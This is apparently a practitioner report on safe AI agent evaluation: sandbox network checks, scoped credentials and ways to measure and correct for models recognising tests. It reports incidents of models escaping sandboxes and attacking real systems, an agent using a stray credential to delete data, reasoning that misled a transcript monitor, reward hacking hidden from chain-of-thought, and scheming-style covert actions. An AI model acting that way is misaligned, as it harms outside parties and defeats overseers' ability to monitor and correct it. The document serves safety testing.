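### Test the network from every machine

A single request from the agent's own machine might have exposed the fault in the Opus 4.7 runs, because that machine had direct internet access. The same request could easily have missed the other faults, because Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during its task, and the research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack.

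The team should therefore set up its own harmless web address outside the sandbox and try to reach it from the agent's machine, from every target machine, and with every credential the agent could find. All the attempts should fail. Under Anthropic's guidance, the only outside connection allowed is to the model itself, and the key for that connection stays outside the sandbox. As with the start-up check for leftover test parts, the team should also deliberately open a path out of the sandbox once and confirm that the test detects it.

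Engineers can test only the paths they think of. Anthropic asks partners to have the model under test check the sandbox too, first by looking for weaknesses in the configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this closely, and the test should run without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is awkward because it asks a model to do what the sandbox exists to prevent, but it is probably better to find a gap this way than during thousands of unsupervised runs.

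Anthropic wants the configuration verified before every evaluation, but long runs also need checks while they are under way. The seven runs in the four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the research model's target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. A check at the start would have found the target working and the task solvable, because the trouble began only when the machine shut down and the model was left looking for it.

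Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete at least several thousand simulations. An automated network test takes minutes, so it fits even that schedule. Developers need the test for their internal evaluations too. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

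### Use names that nobody can own

Domain names ending in .test, .example or .invalid are permanently reserved, so no company can register them. A fictional target with one of these names can't clash with a real website, even if the network is open. Likewise, if the refund agent's invented customers have email addresses at these domains, the addresses can't belong to real people. If testers make up an ordinary-looking domain instead and the sandbox lets email out, a stranger may receive a message meant for an invented customer.

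A reserved domain name is an obvious sign of a test, and a model may recognise it. A team that needs a realistic name can register one and keep renewing it, which costs a few dollars a year. Any stray traffic then goes to the testers' own server.

If the team can do neither, it has to keep checking. Irregular concluded that it should recheck invented domain names before each run, because somebody could register a name that was free when the engineers wrote the scenario.

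A name check alone would have done little to stop the other models. The name clash led Opus 4.7 to a real company, but Mythos 5, the research model and the early Opus 4.6 attacked systems for other reasons. Closing the network would have prevented all four incidents.

### Issue credentials that work in one place

Each environment should have its own credentials, and the live system should reject any that belong to staging. Stripe's separate test and live keys work this way for payments. Before the agent starts, the team can test the separation by trying every staging credential against production with a harmless request, such as reading a status page. If any credential works, the agent shouldn't start.

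A credential should also allow no more than the task requires. An agent fixing a login problem in staging doesn't need to delete storage volumes, even staging ones. If an agent does need to delete things, the platform can delay each deletion by a day or two, as Railway now does for the interface the PocketOS agent used. Backups should be on a different volume from the data and need separate credentials that the agent never sees.

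This is more work than giving the agent one powerful token, because teams with many services will have many more credentials to issue, renew and revoke. Agents will also sometimes stop because they lack permission for a legitimate action. But at PocketOS, the agent responded to a credential problem by finding another credential that happened to work. An agent that tries to get around every obstacle makes broad, forgotten tokens more dangerous than they were when only people could find them.

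### State the scope, and provide a way to stop

The prompt should list what the agent may act on, what it may do there, and what is off limits. It should also cover anything the agent can reach but isn't meant to attack, which AISI's prompt didn't do. In ordinary use, the PocketOS agent would have needed a rule about deleting data anywhere, rather than one about code repositories.

Someone should then solve the task while following those rules. This would have exposed the fault in AISI's prompts, which prohibited the intended solution. Anthropic and AISI have both added checks that tasks are solvable, because an agent with no permitted way to succeed is more likely to try a forbidden one.

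The agent also needs a way to give up, and the team needs to test that it works. The early Opus 4.6 had an exit command that didn't work. The research model took the exit every time Anthropic offered it soon after the target went down. When Anthropic replayed the run from a later point, where the model was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

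Even a clear instruction can lose its effect during a long run. Mythos 5 followed the scope reminder 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time after only three more turns of its own work. In a run of almost 2,000 actions, a sentence at the top of the prompt may have little effect. The harness could repeat the scope at intervals, but a network block stays in force for the whole run without being repeated.

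### Don't rely on the agent's beliefs

Telling an agent truthfully which systems are real doesn't always make it take care with them. It helped in some of Anthropic's replays, but strong hints that the internet was real didn't make Mythos 5 hold back any more often, and Opus 4.7 kept attacking the company after writing that the company was real. For a label to work, it has to be right, the agent has to believe it, and the belief has to change what the agent does. Before a run, a tester can check with any confidence only whether the label is right.

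Monitoring can fail for the same reason. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads transcripts after a run, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor should get its description of the environment from the testers, who have checked it, rather than from the agent.

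Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to such improvements, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. In Anthropic's version, the newer models acted harmfully only when they had written that the environment was fake, which it was. Whatever the explanation, a failure rate of about a third is too high to justify leaving a sandbox open.

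UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also says that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For the refund agent, a test build should be unable to move money even if the agent is convinced that its customers are real. The live agent's approval step should still work if the agent decides that its customers are fake.

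### When a test needs the internet

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access. Real attackers look things up, download tools and use public services, so a model tested offline may seem less dangerous than it would be if a criminal used it. Releasing the model because of that result could do far more harm than a badly run test. AISI gave much the same reason for allowing internet access in its own evaluation.

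The argument is stronger for measuring what a model can do at its best than for measuring how it would choose to behave, because in the 2026 tests Mythos 5 and the research model had real internet access and still wrote that it was fake. Open access also let AISI's agents find what other agents had left behind, which made the results harder to interpret.

Many tests probably need only a few things from the internet. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, and a team can meet much of that need by copying the tools into the sandbox beforehand. If an agent needs live websites, the team can allow a short list of them and block the rest, or let the agent read pages without submitting anything. These setups are less realistic than an open connection, and a test of whether a model can find its own tools would lose some of its value. For most purposes, those drawbacks seem acceptable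 in order to avoid involving strangers.

The testers have moved in this direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests and now requires a justification for each exception. Anthropic also denies access by default. When a partner's test of an unreleased model needs access, Anthropic and the partner will first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. Irregular has promised a white paper on the subject, and OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses requests to enable internet access.

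The decision is much easier for a team testing a refund agent. The agent needs order records, a payment service and a way to write to customers, and the team can supply test versions of all three without connecting the sandbox to anything else.

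## Measuring whether a model can tell a test from real use

A sandboxed refund agent can't pay anyone, but its customers, order records and payment service are all imitations, and the model may notice. Researchers have three main ways to test whether it can tell the difference. They can ask it to sort transcripts into tests and real use, count how often it mentions being tested unprompted, or look for the distinction in its internal activations. These methods can give very different results for the same model, and none of them measures whether the model behaves differently once it recognises a test.

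### Asking a model to sort transcripts

The team collects transcripts from both tests and real use. It shows the model one transcript at a time and asks whether the conversation came from an evaluation. The answer can depend on how the question is worded, so the team asks it in several ways and scores each transcript by the share of "test" answers. A transcript scores 0.8 if the model answers "test" to four out of five questions.

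Researchers usually summarise the scores with AUROC, which is the chance that a random test transcript scores above a random real one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three test transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one test and one real transcript, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives about 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

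*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of this kind. Needham's team tested nine leading models on a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts, which probably offer more clues because they contain tool replies as well as conversation.

EvalDetectBench, published in September 2026, covers 12 models, most of them newer than Needham's, and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best. The study's newest models came out in March 2026, so current ones may well do better.

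These scores are hard to compare with Needham's because the transcripts are different. Some labels are also debatable. For example, the real transcripts in EvalDetectBench include 20 red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful replies, and a model could reasonably classify them as tests.

The choice of questions matters too. Needham's team picked five that worked well and cheaply for GPT-4.1 and put the same five to every model. Li and colleagues started with 20 questions and chose a set for each model by trying every combination of up to five on a fifth of the transcripts. This raised AUROC by as much as 0.08 for some models and made no difference for others. With 21,699 combinations to choose from, the best one will score well partly by chance, so a team using this method should measure AUROC on transcripts it didn't use to choose the questions.

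Relying on a single question can be badly misleading. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether certain coding and office tasks were meant to get practical work done or to measure a model's performance, and it almost never chose measurement. When they asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from production, it chose the benchmark more than 89% of the time. A team that had asked only the first question would have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't recognise these tests.

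### Transcripts that reveal which model wrote them

Suppose the refund shop is about to replace a Claude agent with a GPT agent. Its real transcripts all come from the old agent, and its test transcripts all come from the new one. A model could sort them by the agents' writing styles without detecting any signs of a test.

To measure this effect, Li and colleagues had six models each judge real transcripts from all six. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least like tests. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it should have explained none because every transcript was real.

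The differences between the groups could have arisen because people give different models different work. To check, Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to the user's first message and had the judge write its own reply. The differences shrank, and the order of the groups changed. The requests people had sent to Opus 4.5 now looked the most like tests, so Opus 4.5's transcripts had seemed real mainly because of the model's style.

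Using the model under test to rewrite the end of each real conversation did not fix the problem. Even after Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages this way, the original author still explained about 10% of the variation.

They use a statistical correction instead. They group the real transcripts by the family of the model that wrote them and by whether they show a chat or an agent at work. They then rescale each group's scores to match the average and spread of the scores that the judge gives to real transcripts from its own family. The final score is 90% original and 10% rescaled. If a transcript scored 0.70 and rescaling would make it 0.55, the corrected score is 0.685. The rescaled score gets little weight because some groups contain few transcripts, which makes their averages unreliable.

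The correction raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 and brought the results closer to those from a judge's own family alone. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties. Five yes/no questions allow only six different scores, and the correction adjusts only the scores of real transcripts. A real transcript that tied with a test at 1.0 can drop to 0.985, and the pair then counts as correctly sorted.

A team doesn't need the correction if it can use real transcripts from the same model family as the judge, as Li and colleagues recommend. The refund shop could do this if its new agent used a later version of the same model, but not if it were switching to another company's model.

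### What a direct question can show

Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, because a model that can't identify a test when asked directly probably won't do so unprompted in the middle of a job. A low score is therefore reassuring if the questions were good, but a high score means only that the model can find the clues when told to look for them. Mythos 5, which could recognise real systems when asked but rarely did so during its run, is an extreme case.

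This reasoning assumes the model answers honestly. A model that hid its ability would get a low score, and Li and colleagues say neither they nor earlier researchers have tested for this.

The question itself may also make the model suspicious. AUROC partly protects against this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the word "evaluation" raised every score by 0.1, AUROC would stay the same. But it would change if the question raised suspicion mainly about ambiguous real conversations. No version of this method can rule that out, because every version has to ask the model a question.

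### Why most alarms can be false

When a model or a monitoring program flags a session as a test, the chance that it is one depends partly on how common tests are, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that the session is probably a test.

Suppose the refund shop mixes a few tests into its live traffic, so that 20 of its 2,000 daily sessions, or 1%, are tests. A detector catches 90% of the tests and wrongly flags 5% of real sessions:

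| | Sessions | Flagged as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 20 | 18 |
| Real customers | 1,980 | 99 |
| Total | 2,000 | 117 |

Only 18 of the 117 alarms, about 15%, are tests. If half of the sessions were tests, as in many benchmarks, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be tests. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases.

In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 had similar rates, flagging nearly all the traditional tests and about 5% of the real conversations. If 1% of sessions were tests, about 84% of the flagged sessions would involve real users. For half of the shop's alarms to be right, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

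The shop therefore shouldn't let its live agent be less careful with customers it classifies as testers, because most of those classifications would be wrong.

### Counting unprompted remarks

In the second method, the team runs its ordinary tests without asking the model whether it is being tested. Another model then searches the reasoning and answers for any mention of being tested, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. People check the passages it flags.

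The UK AI Security Institute counted them in simulated research jobs at an AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, report these rates:

| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5's rate was zero, but this doesn't show that it suspected nothing. Souly and colleagues couldn't see its reasoning, and it wrote less than the Claude models when calling tools. A count is only useful for comparing models if the team can read the same kinds of text from each.

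A model that mentions being tested may not firmly believe it. The search counted even hypothetical or uncertain mentions, and the models often went on to do the task and later wrote as if the situation were real.

How a team runs the test can also change the count. AISI used a modified version of Petri, a tool in which a second model plays the users and writes the replies to tool calls. If the model under test refuses or expresses suspicion, the second model can return to an earlier point and try another approach. A team that counted only the final attempts would miss suspicion expressed in the abandoned ones. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for the last attempt, for any attempt and for the average across attempts.

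Models can remark on being tested far less often on other tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they don't believe, and collected three answers to each prompt from each model. GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 0, for no sign of evaluation awareness, to 3, for changing strategy because of it. The share of answers that scored above 0 ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron3-49B to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B. GPT-5.4 was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt, so it may have missed some hints of awareness.

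If a model often remarks that it is being tested, that is a good reason to distrust the test. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because it mentioned being tested so often. A low count of such remarks is much weaker evidence that a test can be trusted.

### When remarks stop but the behaviour doesn't

A model may keep doing something after it stops mentioning it in its reasoning. Google found an example in October 2026, though it involved reward hacking during training rather than the recognition of tests. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly.

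*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The model could lower its penalty by writing less about shortcuts, whether or not it took fewer. The figures are in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the figures don't describe Argon.

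During the run, the use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who had tracked only the words related to hacking would have thought the penalty was working.

If those last two figures apply to the same set of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459.

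In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. The penalty is therefore a more likely cause of the change than a general tendency for models to write less about shortcuts as training goes on.

If a developer penalised a model for writing "this looks like an evaluation", the model might likewise learn to omit the sentence while still recognising evaluations. Google's run doesn't show that this has happened, and accidental pressure on reasoning doesn't always have a large effect. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* covers similar accidents at OpenAI. OpenAI concluded that they were unlikely to have made its models' reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. Anthropic has had such accidents too.

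A team that counts a model's remarks about being tested should find out whether training ever rewarded or penalised the model's reasoning. Most companies that buy access to a model can't check this and have to rely on what its developer publishes.

### Probing a model's internal activations

The third method uses the model's internal activations rather than anything it writes. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it reads a prompt. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one piece of information from those numbers, in this case whether the prompt looks like a test.

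Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair set the same task, but one might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, they recorded the activations at the end of every prompt, subtracted the evaluator version from the real-user version, and averaged the 16 differences. The result is a direction that runs from "evaluator" to "real user":

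```
direction = average of (real-user activations − evaluator activations)
score     = how far a new prompt's activations point along the direction
```

A higher score means that the prompt looks more like real use and less like a test. Heidari and colleagues then tried the probe on prompts that had been created without it, in batches of 100 from MASK and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

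At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models, which is well above chance but far from reliable. Judging the probe by its best layer is also generous, because at several layers, particularly in the Olmo models, it did worse than guessing. In Nemotron3-49B, the standard version worked only in the first few layers.

A probe may also detect something other than tests. MASK prompts differ from real conversations in topic, style and length, and a probe that responded to any of these could sort the two groups quite well. The prompts in each of the 16 pairs have nearly the same wording, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Heidari and colleagues cite a warning by Devbunova (2026) that a prompt's format can confound such probes.

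#### Do the probe and the remarks agree?

The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were mostly not the ones that produced the most remarks, which suggests that the probe and the remarks measure different things. The correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 in every model, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well as the probe.

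The correlation of 0.19 looks slightly worse than it is, because only 6% of answers contain a remark. Even a probe that ranked all of those answers first would reach a correlation of only about 0.4. For Nemotron3-49B, whose remarks were far rarer, the maximum is about 0.07. The comparison with random directions is better evidence that the two measurements disagree, because the rarity of remarks limits the probe and the random directions equally.

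To test whether the direction could affect what a model writes, Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "evaluator" end in four of the models as they answered MASK prompts. On the scale from 0 to 3, the average score for remarks rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Results for Qwen3-32B were erratic, and many settings made it return nothing. Pushing the other way didn't reliably reduce remarks, but they were already rare.

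The direction can therefore make some models write about being tested, but this doesn't show that they use the direction in ordinary work. Pushing a model towards any concept, including that of an evaluator, might make it mention that concept.

#### When the distinction appears in training

The developers of the Olmo models publish copies from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could see when the distinction emerged. It was already present in the base models, which had learned only to predict text. The probe worked better after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers, and its performance changed little after that. The direction also stayed almost the same through the later stages.

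Remarks followed a similar pattern at first, rising in Olmo3-32B from 0.9% of the base model's answers to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning. They then rose again, to 6.1%, in the final version trained to reason at length. In the causal test, the effect grew over training in the 7B model but was strongest in the base version of the 32B model.

A developer can't prevent evaluation awareness just by leaving references to tests out of the later training stages, because models learn a rough distinction between tests and real use from ordinary text. But their ability to tell the two apart jumps after supervised fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tunes its own refund agent has good reason to repeat the measurements afterwards.

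Most teams can't use probes, because companies that sell access to closed models don't usually let customers see the activations. A team using a closed model has to ask it whether it is being tested and count how often its outputs mention being tested.

### Clues in the task and clues in the environment

A high score on any of these measurements doesn't show what gave the test away. The clue may be in the task, such as a request that hardly anyone would make in real life, or in the environment, such as a tool reply that looks fake. The two need different remedies, and AISI found a way to separate them.

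Souly and colleagues started with records of AISI staff using Claude Code for their normal work. They had a model summarise each task, then ran the same tasks in a test environment where a model simulated the user and the tools. Because the tasks were the same, any remaining difference between the test and real use had to come from the environment or from the model that did the work.

In one experiment, Claude models were shown pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. Most of the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, the pre-release version of Opus 4.5, scored 62%.

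Even that 62% may overstate the environment's contribution. All the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge generated its own simulated ones, so Opus 4.5's judgments may partly reflect a difference in style between the two models.

AISI built its version of Petri by studying Claude Code's requests closely and copying its tools, its prompts and the way it manages long conversations. Sonnet 4.5 compared this version with the original Petri on the same kinds of scenario and judged AISI's version less like a test 74% of the time.

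The researchers then used the improved environment for the scenarios they wanted to study, in which a model could sabotage safety research. All the models they asked still said these seemed more like tests than the real records did, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Opus 4.5 also doubted the scenario more when the research would change or replace it.

Better tool replies won't fix this kind of clue. Souly and colleagues argue that it may not always need fixing. If a deployed model would face the same task and become just as suspicious, the test still represents real use. The clue is a problem when the task is common in tests but almost never occurs in deployment, as with most tests meant to catch a model sabotaging research.

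The refund shop is in a better position, because real customers do make dishonest claims. It could copy AISI's method by replaying 100 ordinary claims and 100 doubtful ones from its records in the test environment, with personal details replaced. If the model could tell the ordinary replays from the originals, the environment would need to be more realistic. If the model recognised only the doubtful replays as tests, the shop should check whether it just as often suspects that the original doubtful claims are tests before changing the environment.

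### Clues that testers can remove

Some clues that a task is a test come from its instructions. One transcript in EvalDetectBench is an ordinary business task, a spreadsheet of profits and losses, but the instructions include the line "We will also grade your final message". Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this line as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 described the task as practical-looking and noted that real work gets reviewed too. Only the grader needs to know about the grading, so test writers can remove the line from the agent's instructions.

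Souly and colleagues found several others in transcripts from the original Petri. The model running the test sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, wrote tool replies that were obviously fake, or didn't behave like a real user. In a refund test, the clues might include these:

| Clue | How it might look | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names | Jane Doe, order 12345 | Generate names and order numbers in the shop's usual formats |
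| Empty history | An account with one order and no messages | Add earlier purchases, returns and conversations |
| Implausibly convenient evidence | A note in the file where the customer admits to fraud | Spread the evidence across several records, including some that are irrelevant |
| Convenient tools | A "skip_approval" tool that no employee would need | Give the agent the same list of tools as the live build |
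| Fake tool replies | Every call returns the same short sentence at once | Copy the format, delays and occasional errors of the real service |
| Unnatural customers | A first message that states every relevant fact in perfect order | Base messages on real ones, with typos, omissions and follow-up questions |
| Talk of grading | "We will also grade your final message" | Move it to the grader's instructions |

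Most of these repairs take some work but have no real drawback. Account histories are harder to fix. Real customers' histories would be more convincing than invented ones, but copying them into a test system creates a privacy risk.

Testers also shouldn't make up for a clumsy environment by telling the model that everything is real. That would be false, and a model that detected the falsehood would have more evidence that it was being tested.

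It helps to make one repair at a time and measure after each, because otherwise the team won't know which clue mattered. Small changes are hard to detect. With 100 test transcripts and 100 real ones, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.06, so a fall to 0.77 could easily be chance. Money is less of an obstacle, since Li and colleagues put the cost of repeating their main experiments at $2,627, and a single team with one agent and a few hundred transcripts would spend much less.

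The team should hold back some scenarios and not use them to guide the repairs. Rewriting a scenario until the model stops mentioning tests may make the scenario more realistic, or may only produce a version where the model happens to say nothing. Souly and colleagues mention a similar risk in their own method, where a tool that retries whenever it sees suspicion may find an attempt in which the suspicion is merely harder to see. They expect this effect to be minor with the models they used. Asking the model to sort the held-back transcripts into tests and real use would help show which outcome has occurred, since a model that has only stopped commenting should still be able to pick out the tests.

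## Estimating real behaviour when a model recognises tests

A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves more or less carefully than it otherwise would. Researchers found almost no change in behaviour in some experiments and changes of more than ten percentage points in others.

### Editing a model's reasoning

One way to check whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to change what the model has written about being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. The safety lab Apollo Research did this in a joint study with OpenAI, using situations where a covert action would help OpenAI's o3 model reach a goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed passages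 about being tested from o3's reasoning, and less common when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none.

The effect was clear but partial. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn suggests in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this may be because the model weighs several things besides the test, or because deleting the visible remark leaves an underlying suspicion in place.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that training o3 to avoid covert actions cut their rate from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. It warns that some of this fall could come from o3 recognising tests, because its remarks about being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples. Even if every sample with such a remark would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would explain at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points. The rest must come from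 better behaviour or from suspicion that o3 didn't write down.

In conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller, but lists recognition of tests as a possible factor.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers optimised prompts until models gave wrong answers to questions they could otherwise get right, then replaced the reasoning behind each wrong answer with the model's reasoning from an ordinary prompt. In 2,402 of 2,419 cases, the original reasoning had mentioned the evaluation and the replacement restored the right answer. However, the replacement came from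 a run in which the model had answered correctly, so it would probably have led to the right answer even if the mention of a test hadn't caused the wrong one. The prompts had also pushed the models towards this behaviour, which an ordinary test wouldn't do.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted and removed remarks about tests in open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effects on the models' answers were small at most.

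### Telling a model that it is being tested

Other researchers change the prompt instead of the model's reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. Adding a note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised the models' refusal rate by 13.8 percentage points overall and by 10.6 points in English alone.

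Part of the rise may come from simply having a note about oversight. A note that responses were logged to improve the product raised refusals by 2.5 points, and a note that a safety team would review the logs raised them by 7.1. The 4.6-point difference is probably a better guide to the effect of a test that the model has to infer, because neither note used the word "test" or "evaluation".

The models didn't just refuse everything. The explicit note raised refusals of harmless requests by only 3.9 points.

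The broadest study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026), tested whether 37 open models could detect tests. It also gave 35 of them harmful requests with different introductions, comparing four altered versions with the original for each model. Of these 140 comparisons, 21 showed significant changes, in both directions. Calling the situation hypothetical raised qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points, but had almost no effect on average across the 35 models.

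Two of the introductions make the results harder to interpret:

| Introduction | Harmful requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |

Telling the models that the situation was real had slightly more effect than telling them about a grader. Either sentence may have made them more cautious by making the request seem important, so the difference between the first two rows may not mean that models behave better under test.

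Nayan and colleagues also ran a more detailed experiment on a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its rate of outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when they described a task as hypothetical instead of real. Most of the missing refusals became ambiguous answers, and the compliance rate rose by only about 0.1 points, so the study's often-repeated drop of 5.8 points doesn't mean that harmful behaviour rose by the same amount.

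### Why the findings disagree

The studies change different things. An explicit announcement of a safety test is a much stronger signal than a suspiciously tidy database, and a hypothetical question isn't necessarily a test. The studies also measure different behaviour, and a model that notices a test could refuse more harmful requests but still answer ordinary questions as usual. Garg and colleagues cite work by Changling Li and colleagues (2026), not the EvalDetectBench team, that found models more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability.

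The scoring method can hide an effect. When Nayan and colleagues searched the answers for refusal keywords, they found one significant change in the 140 comparisons. They found the other 20 only when they used a language model to judge the same answers.

Models also differ in how strongly they react to the setting. Garg and colleagues cite Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who compared how often 25 models complied with requests in two settings and found a gap of more than 1% in only five. The o3 results don't contradict this, because o3 could be one of the few that react strongly.

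A model that thinks about being tested does not always behave better. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight outside the scenario. They compared an earlier version of o3 with the released one. In a test that gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The two versions differ in other ways, so metagaming may not have caused the rise in misconduct. But a model can correctly recognise a test and still misjudge which behaviour the grader rewards.

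The evidence suggests that recognising a test can change what some models do, sometimes enough to affect a release decision. It doesn't provide a general correction that a team could apply to its own agent's scores.

### How large the error can be

Suppose a team tests its agent on a set of sessions and counts failures. Four numbers determine how far the result is from the failure rate in real use:

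- q_T is the share of test sessions that the model treats as tests.
- q_D is the share of real sessions that the model treats as tests.
- f_T is the failure rate when the model treats a session as a test.
- f_R is the failure rate when the model treats a session as real.

Both the test result and the real failure rate are weighted averages of f_T and f_R. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

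```
test result = q_T × f_T + (1 − q_T) × f_R
real rate   = q_D × f_T + (1 − q_D) × f_R
error       = (q_T − q_D) × (f_T − f_R)
```

The refund agent fails when it pays a claim it should have refused. Suppose the model treats 60% of test sessions and 5% of real ones as tests, and fails in 0.5% of the sessions it treats as tests and 4% of those it treats as real. Its failure rate will be 1.9% in testing but about 3.8% in real use. With 2,000 real sessions a day, the shop would expect 38 bad payments a day based on the test, but would make about 77.

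The error can also go the other way. A model that thinks no real money is involved may be careless, as some models were in the hacking exercises of 2026. If it fails in 6% of the sessions it treats as tests and 2% of those it treats as real, the test will make the agent look twice as bad as it is:

| Case | q_T | q_D | f_T | f_R | Test shows | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More careful in tests | 60% | 5% | 0.5% | 4% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
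| More careless in tests | 60% | 5% | 6% | 2% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Behaves the same | 60% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Equally suspicious of both | 60% | 60% | 0.5% | 4% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The last two rows show the two ways to get an accurate result. In the last row, the model often suspects a test, but it does so just as often with customers. This can happen when the suspicion comes from a task that is common in real use, a case Souly and colleagues also describe.

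### What the formula assumes

The formula sorts every session into one of two groups, though a model's suspicion may be partial or change during a job. It also combines the suspicion that the money is fake with the suspicion that someone is grading the agent, though the two can have opposite effects. If tests prompt mostly the first suspicion and real sessions mostly the second, f_T will differ between tests and real sessions.

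The most doubtful assumption is that test sessions and real ones are equally difficult. Testers often choose hard cases deliberately. Suppose the test claims are so hard that the refund agent fails in 8.8% of the test sessions it treats as real, while the other numbers stay as in the first row. The measured failure rate would then be about 3.8%, which matches the real rate only because the model's caution offsets the difficulty of the claims. The match could disappear with the next version of either the agent or the test.

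A team also needs to use the same definition of failure in testing and after release. If employees review every test session but customers report only some of the real failures, the agent will seem to do better after release even if it doesn't.

### Estimating the four numbers

No team can observe these four numbers directly, because neither direct questions nor counts of remarks reveal everything a model suspects during a job.

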